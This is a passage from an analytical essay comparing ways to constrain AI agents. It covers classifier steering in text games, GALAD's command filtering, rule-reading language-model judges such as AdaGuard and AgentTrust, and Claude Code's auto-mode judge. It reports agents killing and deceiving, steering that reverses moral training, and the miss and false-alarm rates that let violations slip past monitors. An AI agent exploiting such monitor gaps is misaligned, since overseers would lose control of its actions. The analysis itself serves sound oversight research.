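The researchers justify the choice by arguing that missing a violation is worse than a false alarm, which in these games only makes the agent more cautious. This is reasonable as long as the scores are only used to compare actions on the same menu. If a violent scene raises the violation scores of all the actions equally, the increase cancels out in the softmax.

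Classifier error would not cancel out in a checker that blocks any action above a threshold. When violations are this rare, a classifier's accuracy is almost the same as the share of harmless actions it lets through. The accuracies of the ten classifiers for the violations the team studied multiply to 0.30, so if their false alarms were independent, a checker using all ten would block about 70 per cent of harmless actions. The alarms probably overlap, which would lower the figure, but the unfairness classifier alone would block a third of harmless actions. Raising the threshold would help, but the checker would then miss more violations.

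### Better conduct or worse play

The researchers trained a separate agent for each of ten test games, rewarding it only for points, and then steered it with the classifiers. They chose games that together cover the ten most common violations well. In the table, points are a percentage of those available, and violations are relative to an agent that picks actions at random. For the steered agents and the oracle, the killing and deception columns each describe an agent that targets that violation, while the "all violations" column averages over agents with different targets.

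| Agent | Points | All violations | Killing | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for reward | 29.7 | 162 | 162 | 142 |
| Trained with a penalty for harm | 27.7 | 106 | 102 | 98 |
| Steered, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 | 101 | 79 |
| Steered, α = 1.0 | 11.9 | 95 | 50 | 65 |
| Oracle (true labels) | 13.1 | 82 | 30 | 34 |

At α = 1.0, total violations fall from 162 to 95, but the agent plays no better than one that chooses at random. These games often award points for bad behaviour, so an agent that stops pursuing points will commit fewer violations even without moral guidance. Most of the fall in the total only brings the agent down to the random agent's level. But poor play cannot explain why killing falls to 50 and deception to 65, since the random agent plays just as poorly and scores 100 for both.

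The separation is clearer in another of the paper's experiments, which used the classifiers to steer the agent toward the targeted violation rather than away from it.

| | α = 0.2, discouraged | α = 0.2, encouraged | α = 0.8, discouraged | α = 0.8, encouraged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points | 19.2 | 19.3 | 13.0 | 14.4 |
| All violations | 106 | 108 | 96 | 110 |
| Killing | 104 | 117 | 74 | 144 |
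| Deception | 92 | 111 | 71 | 159 |

With steering at α = 0.2, the agent scores about ten points lower and commits over 50 fewer violations in total, whether the steering discourages violations or encourages them. Moral guidance can't explain the drop when steering encourages violations, so something common to both versions must be responsible. One possible cause is the conversion of Q-values into probabilities, which may make the agent choose actions with lower Q-values more often than before.

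The researchers credit their method with a 62-point reduction in violations at α = 0.5. Judging by the results at 0.4 and 0.6, an agent steered towards violations would also show a reduction, of about 52 points. The gap between steering away from violations and steering towards them is a better measure of moral steering. At α = 0.8, this gap is 70 points for killing and 88 for deception, but only 13 for violations as a whole. The classifiers clearly affect the behaviour they target, but have much less effect on the agent's conduct overall.

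The agent trained with a penalty for harm keeps 93 per cent of the reward-trained agent's points, and its total violations are close to the random agent's. When the team steered this agent at α = 0.2, it lost another nine points while its total violations fell by less than two. Shaping during training therefore gives a much better overall balance between points and violations, while steering afterwards offers control over a particular violation without retraining the agent.

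These averages come from only ten games, which differ greatly. For killing, the reward-trained agent's average of 162 has a standard deviation of 190. Steering produced statistically significant reductions in most types of violation, but not in stealing, spying or trespassing. The paper also gives two figures for physical harm at α = 1.0, 62 and 91, without explaining the difference. Its language-model agents used LLaMA 2 7B, a small model from 2023, and earned about as many points as the random agent, so their results don't indicate how current models would play.

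### One violation in place of another

Even the oracle does not eliminate killing, partly because some scenes offer only actions that count as violations. More often, the agent can choose between violations. The researchers found that killing, physical harm, non-physical harm and seeking power tend to decrease together. Deception and spying tend to increase as these decrease, probably because the games often offer lying or stealing information as the alternative to violence.

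A designer who targets only deception may therefore push the agent towards the stabbing in the example above. The total number of violations would not reveal the problem, because a lie counts as much as a killing. Someone has to decide how much worse a killing is than a lie. The team weighted all attributes equally when it targeted two at once, and left unequal weights to future work.

Steering towards violations could also undo earlier moral training. At α = 0.8, the agent trained with a penalty for harm rose from 102 to 163 for killing and from 98 to 162 for deception, making it at least as bad as the agent trained only for reward. Unfairness did not rise, which is perhaps unsurprising because its classifier had a precision of 1.3 per cent. The researchers regard this reversibility as useful when the original training instilled the wrong values. It also means that the moral training does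 not protect against mistakes by whoever sets the weights.

### Removing options before the agent chooses

A designer can also exclude harmful actions from the options an agent chooses from. Ammanabrolu and colleagues did this in 2022 with GALAD, an agent for the Jiminy Cricket games. Players type commands in these games, and *Zork I* allows about 10^14 at each step. GALAD uses a small language model to suggest a short list of commands, then chooses among them by Q-value.

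The filter works through the training of the small model, which learns to suggest commands by imitating records of other games. For each recorded command, a version of Delphi estimates the probability that it is bad in context. The training loss is then

loss = λ × (1 − P(bad)) × ordinary loss

where λ is a constant. If Delphi gives a theft a 0.9 probability of being bad, the example has only a tenth of its normal influence, so the model rarely learns to suggest such commands. Delphi is about 100 times larger than the small model, and the agent does not need to consult it while playing.

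| Agent | Harm | Share of game completed |
|---|---|---|
| Jiminy Cricket agent with Q-value penalty | 1.48 | 3.39% |
| The same, with GALAD's larger training data | 2.16 | 3.62% |
| GALAD | 1.26 | 3.76% |
| GALAD, with the filter reversed | 2.20 | 3.49% |
| GALAD plus oracle | 0.45 | 3.52% |

Ammanabrolu and colleagues report 25 per cent less harmful behaviour from GALAD than from the next best agent. This figure matches the fall in harm per percentage point of the game completed, from 0.44 to 0.33, while harm itself fell by 15 per cent. GALAD also got slightly further than the version that favoured harmful commands, so the filter did not reduce its progress, at least in the small part of each game that these agents reach.

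The filter's weakness is that it leaves no record of what it removed or why, so nobody can see it working. It makes harmful commands less likely to appear on the list but cannot rule them out. To change the norms, a designer would have to retrain the small model.

### Language models as judges of written rules

A large language model can read a rule and a proposed action together and decide whether the action violates the rule, so it needs no compliance flag. The designer can then change the norms by editing a sentence. The model can also identify which rule the action would violate.

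Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, tested this idea for robots at Google DeepMind. In one example, a robot chef is told to leave the kitchen with the stove on. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024, answered that this violated the constitution, cited the rule about hazards and proposed turning off the stove first. Constitutions generated by language models gave the best results, agreeing with human labels on up to 84.3 per cent of the benchmark, more than with no constitution or one written by people. The wording of the rules made a large difference. One generated constitution rose from 68.7 to 80.6 per cent after a language model repeatedly looked for exceptions and amended the rules to cover them.

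Written rules should matter more when they differ from common sense. Sending a document to a client may be routine at one company and forbidden at another, and a general moral classifier could not distinguish the two cases. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) found that models trained to detect generally unsafe content did not transfer to checking whether an agent had followed a particular policy.

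Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *AdaGuard*, trained small judges for this task. A judge receives a policy of up to 100 rules and a record of what an agent did, then lists every rule the agent broke. Some training examples keep the record and change the policy, and others keep the policy and change the agent's behaviour, so the judge has to compare the record with the policy. The verdict can depend on a rule's wording. If an agent tries to delete a file and fails, it breaks a rule against attempting deletions but not one against deleting files.

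On the team's own test of 1,000 records, the largest judge missed 18 per cent of violations and flagged 3 per cent of the harmless records. It listed exactly the right rules for 77 per cent of the records, compared with 53 per cent for GPT-5.2, a general-purpose model. GPT-5.2 did better on DynaBench, a collection of rules and conversations by other researchers, where it was exactly right 83 per cent of the time and the judge 71 per cent. The judge also flagged 21 per cent of the harmless examples there. Its advantage on the first test probably came partly from training on similar data.

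Half of the records in that test contain a violation, which makes precision look much better than it would be in use. If only one action in 100 broke a rule, the specialised judge's precision would fall from 96 per cent to 21 per cent:

0.01 × 0.822 / (0.01 × 0.822 + 0.99 × 0.032) = 0.21

The next table applies this calculation to several checkers, including two that judge the actions of working software agents. *AgentTrust* (2026) combines fixed rules with a language-model judge. On 630 actions, adding the judge reduced missed violations from 6.1 to 0.9 per cent without adding false alarms. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a judge that compares a programming agent's commands with written rules about what to block.

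| Checker | Violations missed | Harmless cases flagged | Precision if 1 in 100 is a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACHIAVELLI classifier for killing | 6% | 7% | 11% |
| AdaGuard, its team's test | 18% | 3% | 21% |
| AdaGuard, DynaBench | 25% | 21% | 3% |
| GPT-5.2, AdaGuard team's test | 6% | 42% | 2% |
| GPT-5.2, DynaBench | 25% | 9% | 8% |
| AgentTrust, rules and judge | 0.9% | 2.1% | 32% |
| Claude Code judge | 17% | 0.4% | 68% |

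The checkers were tested on different cases, so the table can't be used to rank them, but it shows how much precision depends on the share of harmless cases flagged. For example, the Claude Code judge misses many more violations than AgentTrust but has twice its precision. If only one action in 1,000 were a violation, about five out of six alarms would be false even with the Claude Code judge.

Anthropic accepted more misses in exchange for fewer false alarms. A fast first check missed 6.6 per cent of the dangerous actions and flagged 8.5 per cent of the harmless ones. A slower second check of the flagged actions cut false alarms to 0.4 per cent but raised misses to 17 per cent. The false-alarm rate comes from 10,000 real commands, but the 17 per cent miss rate comes from only 52 dangerous actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent.

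Whether such a miss rate is acceptable depends on what the checker replaces. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a later study in which 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected an agent's commands, and each saw one clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 143 of these dangerous commands, while the judge blocked 937. Anthropic was testing its own product, and people might be more careful with their own code than in a test environment. But the testers also caught fewer dangerous commands as the session went on, from about 17 per cent early on to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. A person who reviews a checker's alarms could become less reliable in the same way if most of those alarms are false.
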